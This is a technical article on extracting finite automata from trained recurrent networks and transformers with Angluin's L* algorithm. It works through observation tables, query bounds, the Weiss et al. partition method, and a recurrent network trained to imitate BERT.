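# Learning finite automata from trained transformers with Angluin-style queries

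## Finite automata and the L* algorithm

Automaton extraction means building a finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of states, that reproduces the behaviour of a trained neural network. Nobody can tell which rule a network follows by reading its numerical weights, whereas an automaton with three states fits in a small diagram.

One family of methods extracts an automaton by querying the network. A program submits chosen strings, records the network's labels, proposes an automaton, and looks for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. These methods are based on L* (read "L star"), an algorithm that the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in 1987 without neural networks in mind. It has since found many applications, including the design and verification of systems (Fisman, *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*). Researchers later applied it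 to recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a memory vector, and then to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) trained one-layer transformers on simple languages and used an extension of L* to extract a machine from each. Most of the evidence on transformers comes from small models like these, trained on languages whose correct automaton the experimenters already knew.

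### Regular languages and the machines that recognise them

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, here nearly always 0 and 1. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and the empty string, written ε, has no symbols. A language is a set of strings. For example, the set of binary strings that start with 1 is a language, and so is Parity, the set of binary strings with an odd number of ones.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. It consists of a set of states *Q*, an alphabet Σ, a start state *q*₀, a transition function δ that maps each state and symbol to a next state, and a set *F* of accepting states. The machine begins in *q*₀, applies δ once per symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in a state from *F*. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

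Parity needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and every 1 switches between them. The language of strings that start with 1 needs three. From the start state, a 1 leads to an accepting state and a 0 leads to a garbage state, meaning a rejecting state that no continuation can leave. The machine then stays in whichever of these two states it reached. Balanced brackets of unlimited depth do not form a regular language, because the machine would have to count arbitrarily many open brackets with a finite number of states. If the nesting depth is capped, the language is regular.

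A Moore machine is a finite automaton in which each state has an output label. A function γ from states to an output alphabet Γ replaces the set *F*, and a DFA is the special case in which Γ contains only "accept" and "reject". The machine produces a label at every step, so it turns a string into a sequence of labels. Transformers do the same, which is one reason Adriaensen and Maene prefer to extract Moore machines. The other reason is that Moore machines make it easier to compare the different tasks used to train transformers on regular languages, since each task amounts to imitating a Moore machine with its own kind of label. In membership prediction, the label is accept or reject. In state prediction, it is the name of the state the automaton has reached. In next-character prediction, it is the set of symbols that could validly come next, together with whether the string could end at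 this point.

### When two prefixes belong to the same state

Many automata can accept the same language, since one can always add redundant states. Defining a unique automaton for a language requires a criterion for when two states are equivalent, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode supplied in the 1950s.

Two prefixes *u* and *v* are equivalent if no continuation distinguishes them, meaning that for every string *w*, *uw* and *vw* are either both in the language or both outside it. Equivalent prefixes can share a state, but any correct DFA must keep inequivalent prefixes in different states. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the number of classes equals the number of states in the minimal automaton, the smallest DFA for the language. This automaton is unique up to the naming of its states. In the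 extraction experiments, the target is the minimal automaton of the language that the transformer was trained on.

The language of strings that start with 1 has three classes of prefixes: the empty string ε alone, all strings that start with 1, and all strings that start with 0. Neither ε nor 0 is in the language, but the continuation 1 separates them, because 1 is in the language and 01 is not. With unlimited bracket nesting, there are infinitely many classes, because any two strings of opening brackets with different lengths belong to different classes. For example, five closing brackets complete a string of five opening brackets but not a string of six.

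The criterion is useful for neural networks because it depends only on strings and their labels. One can therefore apply it to any system that labels strings, without inspecting the system's internals.

### What a transformer computes on a string

A transformer turns a string into a list of vectors, one per position. It first replaces each symbol with a learned vector, and it adds information about the order of the symbols either at this point or in the attention step. Each layer then updates all the vectors. In the attention step, the layer computes a set of weights for each position over the positions it has access to (the weights are non-negative and sum to one), takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the position's own vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, an output layer converts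 each vector into a score for every possible label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. In models where a position has access only to itself and earlier positions, the vector at position *i* depends only on the first *i* symbols and is the prefix representation of those symbols. Adriaensen and Maene also put a special beginning-of-sequence symbol in front of every string, so that their models produce a label even for ε.

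### The table and the four steps

In L*, the learner is the algorithm, and it puts two kinds of query to a teacher, which is whatever supplies the answers. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines both kinds for unknown sets in general. A membership query submits a string and gets back whether it is in the unknown language. An equivalence query submits a proposed automaton and gets back either "yes" or a counterexample, a string on which the proposal and the unknown language differ. The algorithm must succeed whichever counterexample the teacher returns. Angluin calls a teacher that can answer both kinds of query a "minimally adequate teacher".

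When the teacher is a network, the unknown language is the set of strings that the network accepts, which may differ from the language of the training data. If the network mislabels a string, L* cannot detect the error and produces an automaton that makes the same mistake.

The learner records the answers to its queries in an observation table. The rows are labeled by the prefixes in a set *S*, which at first contains only ε, and by every string formed by adding one symbol to a member of *S*. The columns are labeled by a set *E* of suffixes, which also starts with only ε. The cell in row *s* and column *e* holds the label of the string *se*. Comparing two rows is therefore a partial Myhill-Nerode test. If they differ in column *e*, the two prefixes certainly belong to different states, because the continuation *e* tells them apart. Equal rows mean only that no continuation tried so far separates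 the prefixes. Whenever the learner proposes a wrong automaton, it has treated prefixes with equal rows as the same state when they belong to different ones.

The algorithm, as Adriaensen and Maene set it out, runs through these steps:

1. **Check that the table is closed.** Each one-symbol extension of a prefix in *S* must have the same row as some member of *S*. Otherwise a transition would lead to a state that the table does not yet contain. The remedy is to add the offending extension to *S* and fill in the new cells with membership queries.
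2. **Check that the table is consistent.** If two members of *S* have equal rows, then their extensions by the same symbol must have equal rows too. Otherwise one state would have two different successors on one symbol. Suppose the extensions by symbol *a* differ in column *e*. Then the suffix *ae* separates the original two prefixes, so the learner adds *ae* to *E* and fills in the new column.
3. **Build the proposal.** Each distinct row among the members of *S* becomes a state. The row of ε is the start state, a state accepts if its entry in column ε is "accept", and reading symbol *a* in the state of *s* leads to the state of *sa*. Closedness guarantees that each transition has a destination, and consistency that it has only one.
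4. **Ask the equivalence query.** On "yes", stop. On a counterexample, add it and all its prefixes to *S*, fill in the table, and return to step 1.

Angluin proved that an automaton built from a closed and consistent table agrees with every entry in that table. So once a counterexample and its true label are in the table, L* cannot propose the same automaton again.

The algorithm for learning a Moore machine is the same, except that the learner stores output labels in the cells instead of yes or no, and takes each state's label in the proposal from column ε.

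### A complete run on "strings that start with 1"

Each cell of the table holds 1 for accept or 0 for reject. The learner first queries the strings ε, 0 and 1, and the answers are 0, 0 and 1. The row for the prefix 1 differs from the row for ε, the only prefix in *S*, so the table is not closed. The learner moves 1 into *S* and queries its extensions 10 and 11, which are both in the language.

| Prefix | In *S*? | Column ε |
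|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | no | 0 |
| 10 | no | 1 |
| 11 | no | 1 |

After five membership queries the table is closed. It is also consistent, since the two members of *S* have different rows. The learner proposes an automaton with two states, which stays in the rejecting state while it reads zeros, moves to the accepting state at the first 1, and remains there. This is the minimal automaton for "contains a 1", which fits all the query results so far but is not the target language.

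The strings ε and 0 share a row even though the continuation 1 distinguishes them, because the only column so far is ε.

The learner now makes its first equivalence query. Suppose the teacher returns 01, which the proposed automaton accepts but the language excludes. The learner adds 01 and its prefix 0 to *S* and queries four new strings, 00, 01, 010 and 011, which all get the label 0. (It could skip the query on 01, because the counterexample already determines that label.) The table is still closed, but it is inconsistent because ε and 0 have equal rows while their extensions by the symbol 1 have different entries, 1 for the string 1 and 0 for the string 01. The learner therefore adds the suffix 1 to *E*. Filling the new column takes five more queries, on 101, 111, 001, 0101 and 0111, because earlier queries already cover the other four cells.

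| Prefix | In *S*? | Column ε | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | no | 0 | 0 |

The members of *S* now have three distinct rows, and the table is closed and consistent. The learner proposes the three-state target machine, with start state (0, 1), accepting state (1, 1) and garbage state (0, 0). The second equivalence query returns "yes". The run took 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 distinct membership queries and two equivalence queries.

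Without the counterexample 01, the learner would have stopped at the hypothesis "contains a 1", and nothing in the first table would have revealed the error. Missing every counterexample would be unlikely here, since nearly half of all long binary strings start with 0 and contain a 1, and each of these is a counterexample.

The task is easier if the teacher returns the name of the target machine's state instead of accept or reject. Then ε, 0 and 1 get three different labels, so the learner puts all three into *S*, queries 00, 01, 10 and 11, and has the correct machine after seven membership queries. Its first equivalence query returns "yes". Adriaensen and Maene describe the accept-or-reject task as a partially observable version of state prediction. In that version, the learner can't distinguish two states with the same label until the table includes a suffix that separates them.

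### How many queries the algorithm needs

Let *n* be the number of states in the minimal automaton and *m* the length of the longest counterexample the teacher returns. Angluin showed that L* runs in time polynomial in *n* and *m*. For a binary alphabet and strings of length at most *m*, *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) states that the original algorithm uses O(*n*) equivalence queries and O(*mn*²) membership queries.

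The first bound follows from the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Different rows correspond to different classes, so no proposal has more than *n* states. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the next proposal, so L* makes at most *n* equivalence queries, as *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)* (2017) argues.

The second bound comes from counting the table's cells. Repairing closedness adds at most *n* − 1 strings to *S*, and at most *n* − 1 counterexamples add up to *m* strings each, so *S* has at most *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) members. With a two-symbol alphabet, the table has at most three times that many rows. Each consistency repair adds one suffix to *E* and splits at least one state, so the table has at most *n* columns. The maximum number of cells therefore grows as *mn*². For the run above, with *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, the bound is 63 cells, while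 the learner asked about 14 distinct strings.

The factor *m* comes from putting every prefix of a counterexample into the table, so long counterexamples require many queries. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a method that needs fewer. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) states that it reduces the number of queries needed to analyse one counterexample from O(*m*) to O(log *m*). The method replaces the first *i* symbols of the counterexample with the string in *S* that stands for the state the proposal has reached by then. With *i* = 0 the string is the counterexample itself and gets its true label, while with *i* = *m* it gets the label the proposal predicted. The two labels differ, so the label must change somewhere in between, and a binary search finds one such change. The part of the counterexample after that point is a suffix that splits a state.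 On the counterexample 01, replacing the leading 0 with ε gives the string 1, which already has a different label, so the remaining suffix is again 1. With this rule the example needs 11 distinct membership queries instead of 14.

Neither membership queries nor equivalence queries alone are enough to learn a regular language efficiently. Membership queries can never identify the language on their own, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. A learner with only equivalence queries could eventually find it by proposing every automaton in turn, but *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) cites a 1990 proof by Angluin that no polynomial-time algorithm exists using only one kind of query.

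An example in Angluin's 1988 paper shows how much a learner can depend on counterexamples. Suppose a language contains a single binary string of length *n*. A DFA with *n* + 2 states recognises it, but a learner that can ask membership queries and is told only whether each automaton it proposes is correct needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. For *n* = 30, that is more than a billion queries to learn a 32-state DFA. If the teacher also returns counterexamples, L* first proposes the automaton that rejects every string, and the only possible counterexample is the one string in the language.

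### Why a network can answer only one kind of query

Membership queries suit a trained network well because each one takes a single pass through the model. The learner feeds in the string and takes the label at the last position as the answer.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) identifies equivalence queries as the greatest challenge in using L* in practice. This difficulty does not arise when the teacher has a DFA of its own. The teacher runs both machines on the same symbols from their start states and visits each pair of states that they can reach together. If one state of a pair accepts and the other rejects, the symbols that led there form a counterexample. If there is no such pair, the machines accept the same strings. A proposal with *k* states and a target with *n* have at most *kn* pairs, so the search ends. In the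 example, the search finds a counterexample in two steps. After 0, the proposal still needs a 1 to accept, while the target is in its garbage state. After 01, the proposal accepts and the target does not.

A transformer has no list of states to pair up. It computes vectors of real numbers, and two prefixes that lead the target machine to the same state usually produce different vectors. The set of strings it accepts may not even be regular, in which case no finite automaton is correct and the true answer to every equivalence query is "no". Testing every string is also impractical. Adriaensen and Maene trained their models on strings of length 32, and there are about 8.6 billion binary strings up to that length. Even if an automaton and the transformer agreed on all of them, they could still differ on longer strings, because without a known number of states there is no length at which checking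 can safely stop.

Running L* on a network therefore requires a substitute for the equivalence query. One can test the proposed automaton on randomly drawn strings, or compare it with a rough second automaton built from a partition of the network's activation space into regions that each count as one state. With either method, a counterexample is as reliable as in the original algorithm, since a single pass through the network confirms it. But a "yes" is weaker than in Angluin's algorithm, because it means only that the search found no disagreement.

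## The recurrent-network method and what a transformer lacks

A recurrent network keeps its memory of the string in a vector that a program can read after every symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used this vector to answer equivalence queries. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply Angluin-style learning to a trained recurrent network. Their longer journal article, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (extended Version)* (2024), covers more networks and includes experiments that switch off parts of the method.

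### A network as an automaton with too many states

A recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings has a start vector *h*₀, an update function *g* that computes the next vector from the current one and the next symbol, and a classifier *f* that maps a vector to "accept" or "reject". A DFA has the same parts, so we can treat the network as an automaton whose states are vectors of real numbers, though there may be infinitely many of them. After training on a regular language, the vectors tend to cluster, and since the 1990s researchers have tried to recover a DFA by dividing the vector space into regions and treating each region as a state.

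Omlin and Giles set out the basic procedure in 1996. They cut each coordinate of the hidden state into equal intervals, which divides the state space into boxes. Starting from *h*₀, the program feeds each symbol to the network and records which box the next vector lands in. It repeats this step only from the first vector to reach each box, so that vector alone determines the label and transitions of the whole box.

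The problem is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Omlin and Giles worked with networks of eight hidden values, where two intervals per coordinate give 256 boxes. The smallest networks in the 2017 experiments had at least 50 coordinates, which gives at least 2⁵⁰ boxes, or more than a quadrillion. When Weiss and colleagues ran the procedure on their networks for up to 1,000 seconds each, it often produced automata with over 60,000 states that still lacked the transitions needed to read most long strings. Clustering the vectors with a standard algorithm such as k-means gives far fewer regions, but the experimenter has to choose the number of regions in advance. Neither approach can detect when a region contains prefixes that the network treats differently.

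### Two automata and two kinds of conflict

Weiss and colleagues begin with a partition with one region, and they split a region only when an L* proposal shows that it is too coarse. At each equivalence query the program therefore has two automata as guesses about the network, the L* proposal and the one it reads off the current partition by Omlin and Giles's procedure. If they disagree on a string, at least one is wrong about it, and a membership query shows which.

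To find such a string, the program walks through both automata in parallel:

1. Begin with *h*₀ and the start state of the proposal, and record that the region of *h*₀ corresponds to that state.
2. Take the next vector from a queue, so that short prefixes come before long ones. Compare the network's label for it with the label of the corresponding proposal state.
3. If the walk has not yet expanded this vector's region, feed each symbol to the network from here and make the same moves in the proposal. Record which proposal state each newly reached region corresponds to, and put the new vectors in the queue. If the walk has expanded the region before, go no further from this vector.
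4. When the queue is empty, accept the proposal.

L* always proposes a minimal automaton, in which no two states are equivalent. So if the two automata accept the same strings, each region must correspond to exactly one state of the proposal. Several regions may correspond to the same state, because the partition can be finer than necessary.

A *classification conflict* occurs when the network and the proposal give the current prefix different labels. The prefix is then a counterexample, and the program returns it to L*.

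A *partitioning conflict* occurs when the walk enters a region that already corresponds to one proposal state, *q*₁, while the proposal is in another, *q*₂. Let *u* and *v* be the prefixes that led there. Since *q*₁ and *q*₂ are not equivalent, some suffix *s* separates them, and a breadth-first search in the proposal finds it. The proposal gives *us* and *vs* different labels, but the partition automaton gives them the same label because it has *u* and *v* in one state. The program runs both strings through the network. If the network contradicts the proposal on either string, that string is a counterexample. If the network agrees with the proposal on both, the region contains two prefixes with different futures. The program then tries *s* on every other prefix that has reached the region during this walk, and splits the region only if none of them gives a counterexample.

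To split the region, the program trains a support vector machine to separate the vector of *v* from the vectors that reached the region earlier. This classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, which leaves room around *v* for vectors that behave like it. A Gaussian kernel lets the boundary curve. A decision tree stores the splits, with one support vector machine at each inner node and one region at each leaf. Each split adds exactly one region. If the classifier fails to separate *v* from all the other vectors, a later conflict can trigger another split. After each split, the walk starts again with the finer partition, which the program also keeps for the next equivalence query.

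A badly drawn region cannot add a false state to the proposal, because the proposal's states all come from labels that the network gave to actual strings. But the program can accept a wrong proposal if the partition automaton contains the same error.

### Keeping the search from stopping too early

This can easily happen, as with the language "strings that start with 1". Suppose a network has learned it perfectly and L* proposes "contains a 1", with a rejecting state N for "no 1 yet" and an accepting state Y. The partition has one region. The walk matches that region with N at ε and again at 0. At 1 the proposal moves to Y but the network's vector stays in the same region, which is a partitioning conflict. The empty suffix separates N from Y, and the network's labels for ε, 0 and 1 match the proposal's, so the program splits the vector of 1 from those of ε and 0.

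On the second walk, the vectors of 0 and ε lie in the same region. The walk has already expanded that region, so it never tries 00 or 01. If the vectors of 10 and 11 fall into the new region with 1, they match Y, the queue empties, and the program accepts the wrong automaton, having missed a counterexample of length two.

Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split drastic. They compare the vector that caused the conflict with the mean of the vectors it conflicts with, pick the *d* coordinates in which the two differ most, and split the whole space at the midpoint between the two values in each of those coordinates. With *d* = 10, their usual setting, this produces up to 1,024 regions. In the example, a single cut that puts 0 and ε in different regions is enough, because the walk then expands 0 and finds 01.

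They also supply one accepted and one rejected string as starting examples, and check both at every equivalence query. These examples help when almost every short string is rejected. For simple e-mail addresses, L* first proposes an automaton with a single rejecting state, and the short accepted string "0@m.com" refutes it. When no such examples are available, one can test random strings before accepting a proposal. The extended version does this with 100 strings of at most ten symbols each in its experiments on small regular languages.

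Without the drastic split and the random strings, the method hardly works. Weiss and colleagues tested this on GRU networks, a common recurrent design, with a hidden size of 100 that had learned random languages whose minimal automata have ten states. With both techniques, the extracted automata matched the networks on practically all random test strings. Without them, the program accepted L*'s first proposal every time, the automata had 1.7 states on average, and agreement fell to about 55%.

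A time limit deals with the opposite problem, an extraction that does not end. When it expires, the program returns the latest L* proposal. Allowing more time improves accuracy surprisingly little. In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues used networks that had learned their languages badly, with less than 80% accuracy on average. For LSTM networks (the other common recurrent design) of hidden size 50, they raised the limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds. The average proposal grew from 116 to 810 states, but agreement with the network on random strings of length 1,000 rose only from 85% to 90%. The partition automaton stayed at 66%, so returning it instead would have given a less accurate result. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average. Most of the time went into filling L*'s observation table, and each of the 1,000-second runs spent at least 314 seconds on a single revision of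 the proposal. The program returns the shortest counterexample it has found because long ones often made the proposals much larger without making them more accurate.

### How it compares with random search

The usual benchmark for extraction is the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over 0 and 1 whose largest automata have five states. The method recovered all seven from GRU networks in under a second each. In the extended version, L* using only random strings for its equivalence queries also recovered all seven, in about ten seconds each, so the partition's only benefit on easy languages is saving a little time.

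Balanced brackets are a better test. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of brackets and lower-case letters, 28 symbols in all, with nesting up to depth 11. Both networks labelled all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The language is not regular, so L* can only produce approximations, and each of its early proposals handled brackets up to some depth and failed beyond it. Each search for counterexamples had 400 seconds:

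| Network | Search | Counterexamples | Greatest depth handled | Agreement on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | partition | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

The partition search produced (()), then ((())), and so on, nearly always one level deeper than before, and never needed more than 14 seconds to find a counterexample. Random search took 231.5 seconds to find its last counterexample for the LSTM, a string of 24 symbols, most of them irrelevant letters. It was slower because nested balanced strings are rare among uniform draws. The only balanced string of four symbols with two levels of nesting is (()), which a uniform draw produces on average once in 28⁴ = 614,656 attempts, and the random search tried at most 1,000 strings of each length.

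Near the end of the GRU run, the partition search also returned an unbalanced string that the network accepts despite its perfect training score. An LSTM trained to recognise e-mail addresses had more such mistakes. It scored 100% on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings, yet the method soon found that it wrongly accepts "25.net". Random search found no counterexample in 400 seconds apart from the starting example. Although the method found errors in this network, it failed to extract an accurate automaton. After 178 seconds L* produced one with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next revision ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA describes what the network had learned.

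Weiss (2021) compares the two searches in her lecture slides, *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*. She describes partition refinement as faster but complicated and dependent on access to the network's internals, and random sampling as slower but simple and usable on a black box. A program can also read all of a transformer's internals, but it is difficult to find a part of them that plays the role of the state vector.

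### Why a transformer's last vector is not a state

In a recurrent network, the next vector depends only on the current vector and the next symbol. So if two prefixes *u* and *v* have the same vector, they will still have the same vector after the same continuation is added to both. If some continuation gets different labels after *u* and after *v*, then the vectors of *u* and *v* must differ. The refinement step relies on this to guarantee that the support vector machine has two distinct points to separate.

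The obvious counterpart in a transformer is the vector at the last position after the final layer, from which the model computes its label. But no later position ever reads this vector. When another symbol arrives, attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below, at all the earlier positions. In a one-layer model, that input is just the embedded symbols of the string. The final vector is an output and not a memory, and a model that only has to accept or reject can get by with a final vector that determines the current label and nothing more. (If the training labels name the target machine's states, a correct model's final vector must at least determine the state.)

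A toy model illustrates the difference. It has one layer, no information about order, and uniform attention, so each position takes the average of the symbols so far. The last vector consists of this average and the last symbol, and the model accepts if the average is at least 0.35.

| Prefix | Last vector | Label | Average after appending 0 | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1/2, 0) | accept | 1/3 | reject |
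| 1100 | (1/2, 0) | accept | 2/5 | accept |

The two prefixes have identical vectors, but appending a 0 to each gives strings with different labels. This happens because the vector does not record the string's length, and an extra 0 lowers an average over two symbols more than an average over four. A region that contains this vector therefore has no single successor for the symbol 0, no matter how small the region is.

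The toy model's language is not regular, so no finite automaton recognizes it, but the same problem arises with regular languages. Take the strings whose third symbol from the end is 1. The minimal automaton has eight states, one for each combination of the last three symbols (missing symbols count as 0). A transformer can recognize this language with only four possible last vectors. Each position attends to the position two places back and copies its symbol, so the last vector holds only that symbol and the current one. The prefixes 000 and 010 both have the vector (0, 0), and the model rejects both. After one more 0, it rejects 0000 but accepts 0100.

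Suppose L* has proposed the correct eight-state automaton for this model, so no counterexample exists. The four possible vectors can be partitioned into at most four regions, too few to match eight inequivalent states, so every walk ends in a partitioning conflict. Eventually the conflict involves two identical vectors, which no classifier can separate. The program keeps restarting the walk until the time limit expires, then returns the correct automaton without having accepted it.

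Exact ties like these are unlikely in a trained model because softmax attention gives every accessible position some weight, and some trace of each symbol usually remains. But the trace may be so faint that a split based on it does not generalize to other prefixes.

Adriaensen and Maene argue that the method works for any network whose chosen vectors are consistent, meaning that they can be divided into clusters that each contain only accepted prefixes or only rejected ones. Both toy models satisfy this condition, which concerns only the vectors' labels. The parallel walk also needs each region to have one successor per symbol, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained transformers meet that requirement.

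### What could take the place of a state

The last-position vector is still the easiest thing to try. It has the same size for every string, so a support vector machine can compare prefixes of any length. To get the next vector, the program reruns the transformer on the whole prefix plus one symbol. Adriaensen and Maene use final-layer vectors this way.

In some transformers, such as BERT, every position has access to the entire string. BERT puts a special classification token in front of the text, and a classifier computes the label from that token's final vector. This vector also has a fixed size, but it has the same weakness as the last-position vector, because the model recomputes it from all the symbols whenever the string changes.

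The stored keys and values form a state. In each layer, every position has a key, which determines how much weight other positions give it, and a value, which goes into their weighted averages. If positions attend only backwards, a new symbol leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged, and these, together with the incoming symbols, determine everything the model will compute from then on. But this state grows with the string. A single layer with vectors of 16 numbers typically stores 32 numbers per symbol, or 1,024 after 32 symbols. A DFA with a loop must treat prefixes of different lengths as the same state, and there is no obvious way to put a list of 32 keys and a list of 33 into one region of a common space. For the averaging model, one can compress the store to two numbers, the count of ones and the length. These are enough to determine how the model will respond to any further symbols,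 but they take infinitely many values. Standard softmax attention has no equivalent recurrence with a state of fixed size, though some other forms of attention do.

The remaining candidate, the prefix's row in the observation table, needs no activations. With the suffixes ε and 0, the averaging model gives 10 the row (accept, reject) and 1100 the row (accept, accept), so the table separates two prefixes that the last vector cannot. But L* already builds its proposed automaton from these rows, so a second automaton built from them would be the same, and a parallel walk through the two would find no differences. The search for counterexamples then has to rely on sampled strings, unless one trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and partitions that network's state space instead.

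## Extraction through a recurrent imitation of BERT

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) train a transformer to label strings, then train a recurrent network to imitate it. They run the extraction method of Weiss and colleagues on the recurrent network, which supplies the state vector the method needs. The work is still a preprint, and dblp's page *Yihao Zhang 0012* listed no peer-reviewed version in March 2026.

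### How the stand-in imitates the transformer

The experiments use BERT and two related models: ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer, and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. All three compute the label from the final vector of the classification token, and Zhang and colleagues treat this vector as the transformer's state.

Let *t*(*w*) be the classification vector for the string *w*, and *f* the classifier that turns it into a label. The stand-in has a start vector and an update function *g*, so its state after *w* and one more symbol *a* is *r*(*wa*) = *g*(*r*(*w*), *a*). Its training combines two losses:

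- The label loss compares *f*(*r*(*w*)) with *f*(*t*(*w*)), and is large when the two networks label *w* differently.
- The state loss grows with the distance between *r*(*w*) and *t*(*w*).

The transformer's trained classifier, *f*, appears on both sides of the label loss, and its weights stay frozen while training adjusts the stand-in's recurrent part. To get the labels right, the stand-in therefore has to map accepted strings to states that *f* classifies as accepted. If it had its own classifier, it could arrange its states completely differently and still get the labels right.

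The two losses partly support each other. Suppose *f* is a single linear layer that accepts a vector *x* when *c*·*x* + *b* > 0. The distance from *t*(*w*) to the boundary between accept and reject is |*c*·*t*(*w*) + *b*| / ‖*c*‖. If *r*(*w*) is closer to *t*(*w*) than this distance, the stand-in always gives *w* the same label as the transformer. An imperfect copy of *t*(*w*) is therefore enough when the transformer classifies *w* with high confidence.

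But the losses can also conflict, because a classification vector need not determine what happens after the next symbol. Suppose two prefixes *u* and *v* have the same classification vector, but the vectors of *ua* and *va* are a distance *D* apart. A stand-in that copied the vectors of *u* and *v* exactly would have *r*(*u*) = *r*(*v*), and therefore *r*(*ua*) = *r*(*va*). By the triangle inequality, this shared vector is at least *D*/2 away from one of its two targets. If the transformer accepts *ua* and rejects *va*, the stand-in also mislabels one of them. To get both labels right, it must keep *u* and *v* apart, which increases the state loss. Small differences in directions that *f* ignores can achieve this while adding little to the state loss, but the stand-in then stores information that the transformer's classification vector does not contain.

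The public code for the Weiss method, tech-srl's *Lstar Extraction* (2018), runs on any network that supplies three functions. The first labels a whole string. The second returns the start vector and whether it is accepting. The third takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state and its label. A transformer can supply only the first two, so the stand-in's *g* supplies the third.

### Agreement on the test strings

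Zhang and colleagues used the Tomita grammars, divisibility languages (in which membership depends on a remainder) and bracket languages, with about a thousand strings per language. Their main table lists three rates for each language: how often the transformer labels a string correctly, how often the stand-in gives the same label as the transformer, and how often the extracted DFA gives the same label as the transformer.

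Keeping these rates separate helps locate a failure. If the first rate is low, the transformer has not learned the language, and a faithful DFA should be wrong about the language too. If the second is low, the imitation has failed. If the stand-in matches the transformer on every test string but the DFA does not, the extraction must be at fault.

For the languages that the transformers had learned, the rates are mostly 1.0. The DFA's agreement with the transformer is slightly lower for Tomita 3, at 0.973, and much lower for Tomita 5 and divisibility by 3. As a baseline for the low figures, the last column below gives the approximate score of a one-state DFA that rejects everything, when compared on random strings with a transformer that has learned the language perfectly.

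| Language | Accepted strings | Agreement of extracted DFA | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | no odd run of zeros after an odd run of ones | 0.973 | close to 1 on long strings |
| Tomita 5 | even number of zeros and even number of ones | 0.757 | 0.75 |
| Tomita 6 | zeros minus ones divisible by 3 | 0.760 | 0.67 |
| Divisibility by 3 | remainder 0 | 0.691 | 0.67 |

On such strings, the automata for Tomita 5 and divisibility by 3 would hardly beat the trivial one. If the test set had equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, the trivial automaton would score 0.5 for every language. The 0.973 for Tomita 3 would then be a good result, but the other automata would still mislabel between a quarter and a third of the strings. Either way, an agreement of 0.7 is too low for the diagram of the DFA to explain what the transformer does. Some of the automata are also hard to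 read because they have roughly 30 states, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

The ablation supports matching vectors as well as labels. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the state loss, agreement on Tomita 6 fell from 0.760 to 0.510, which is no better than chance. A likely reason is that labels carry little information about this language. Its minimal automaton has three states, one for each remainder, and two of them reject. Labels distinguish the two kinds of rejected string only through the labels of longer strings. The classification vector may differ between the two kinds, in which case the state loss trains the stand-in on that difference directly. Even with the state loss, though, agreement was modest.

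The results at 1.0 have a different weakness, since the test strings resemble the training strings. This matters for all three rates because a transformer, its imitation and a DFA can agree perfectly on strings of familiar lengths but disagree on longer ones. The number of strings also limits what a perfect score can establish. If a DFA agrees with the transformer on 1,000 independently drawn strings, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on less than about 0.3% of strings from the same source, but this bound doesn't apply to strings from a different source. For comparison, there are 1,023 binary strings of at most nine symbols and more than a million with exactly 20.

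### The Parity anomaly

For Parity, the stand-in agrees with the transformer on 49.9% of strings, which is no better than guessing, but the DFA extracted from the stand-in agrees with the transformer on 99.6%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

The DFA and the transformer differ on only 0.4% of the test strings. If the stand-in's agreement with the transformer was measured on the same strings, its agreement with the DFA can differ from that rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. The DFA would then agree with the stand-in on between 49.5% and 50.3% of the strings, so it would not describe the stand-in's behaviour on the test set.

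One possible cause is that the stand-in labels short strings correctly and fails on longer ones. Parity is an unusually easy language for L*. The learner first queries ε, 0 and 1 and gets reject, reject and accept. The row for 1 differs from the row for ε, so the learner adds 1 to the table's main rows and queries 10 and 11, which get accept and reject. The table is now closed and consistent, and the first proposal is the two-state target machine. The learner has used five labels, all for strings of at most two symbols, and needs no counterexample.

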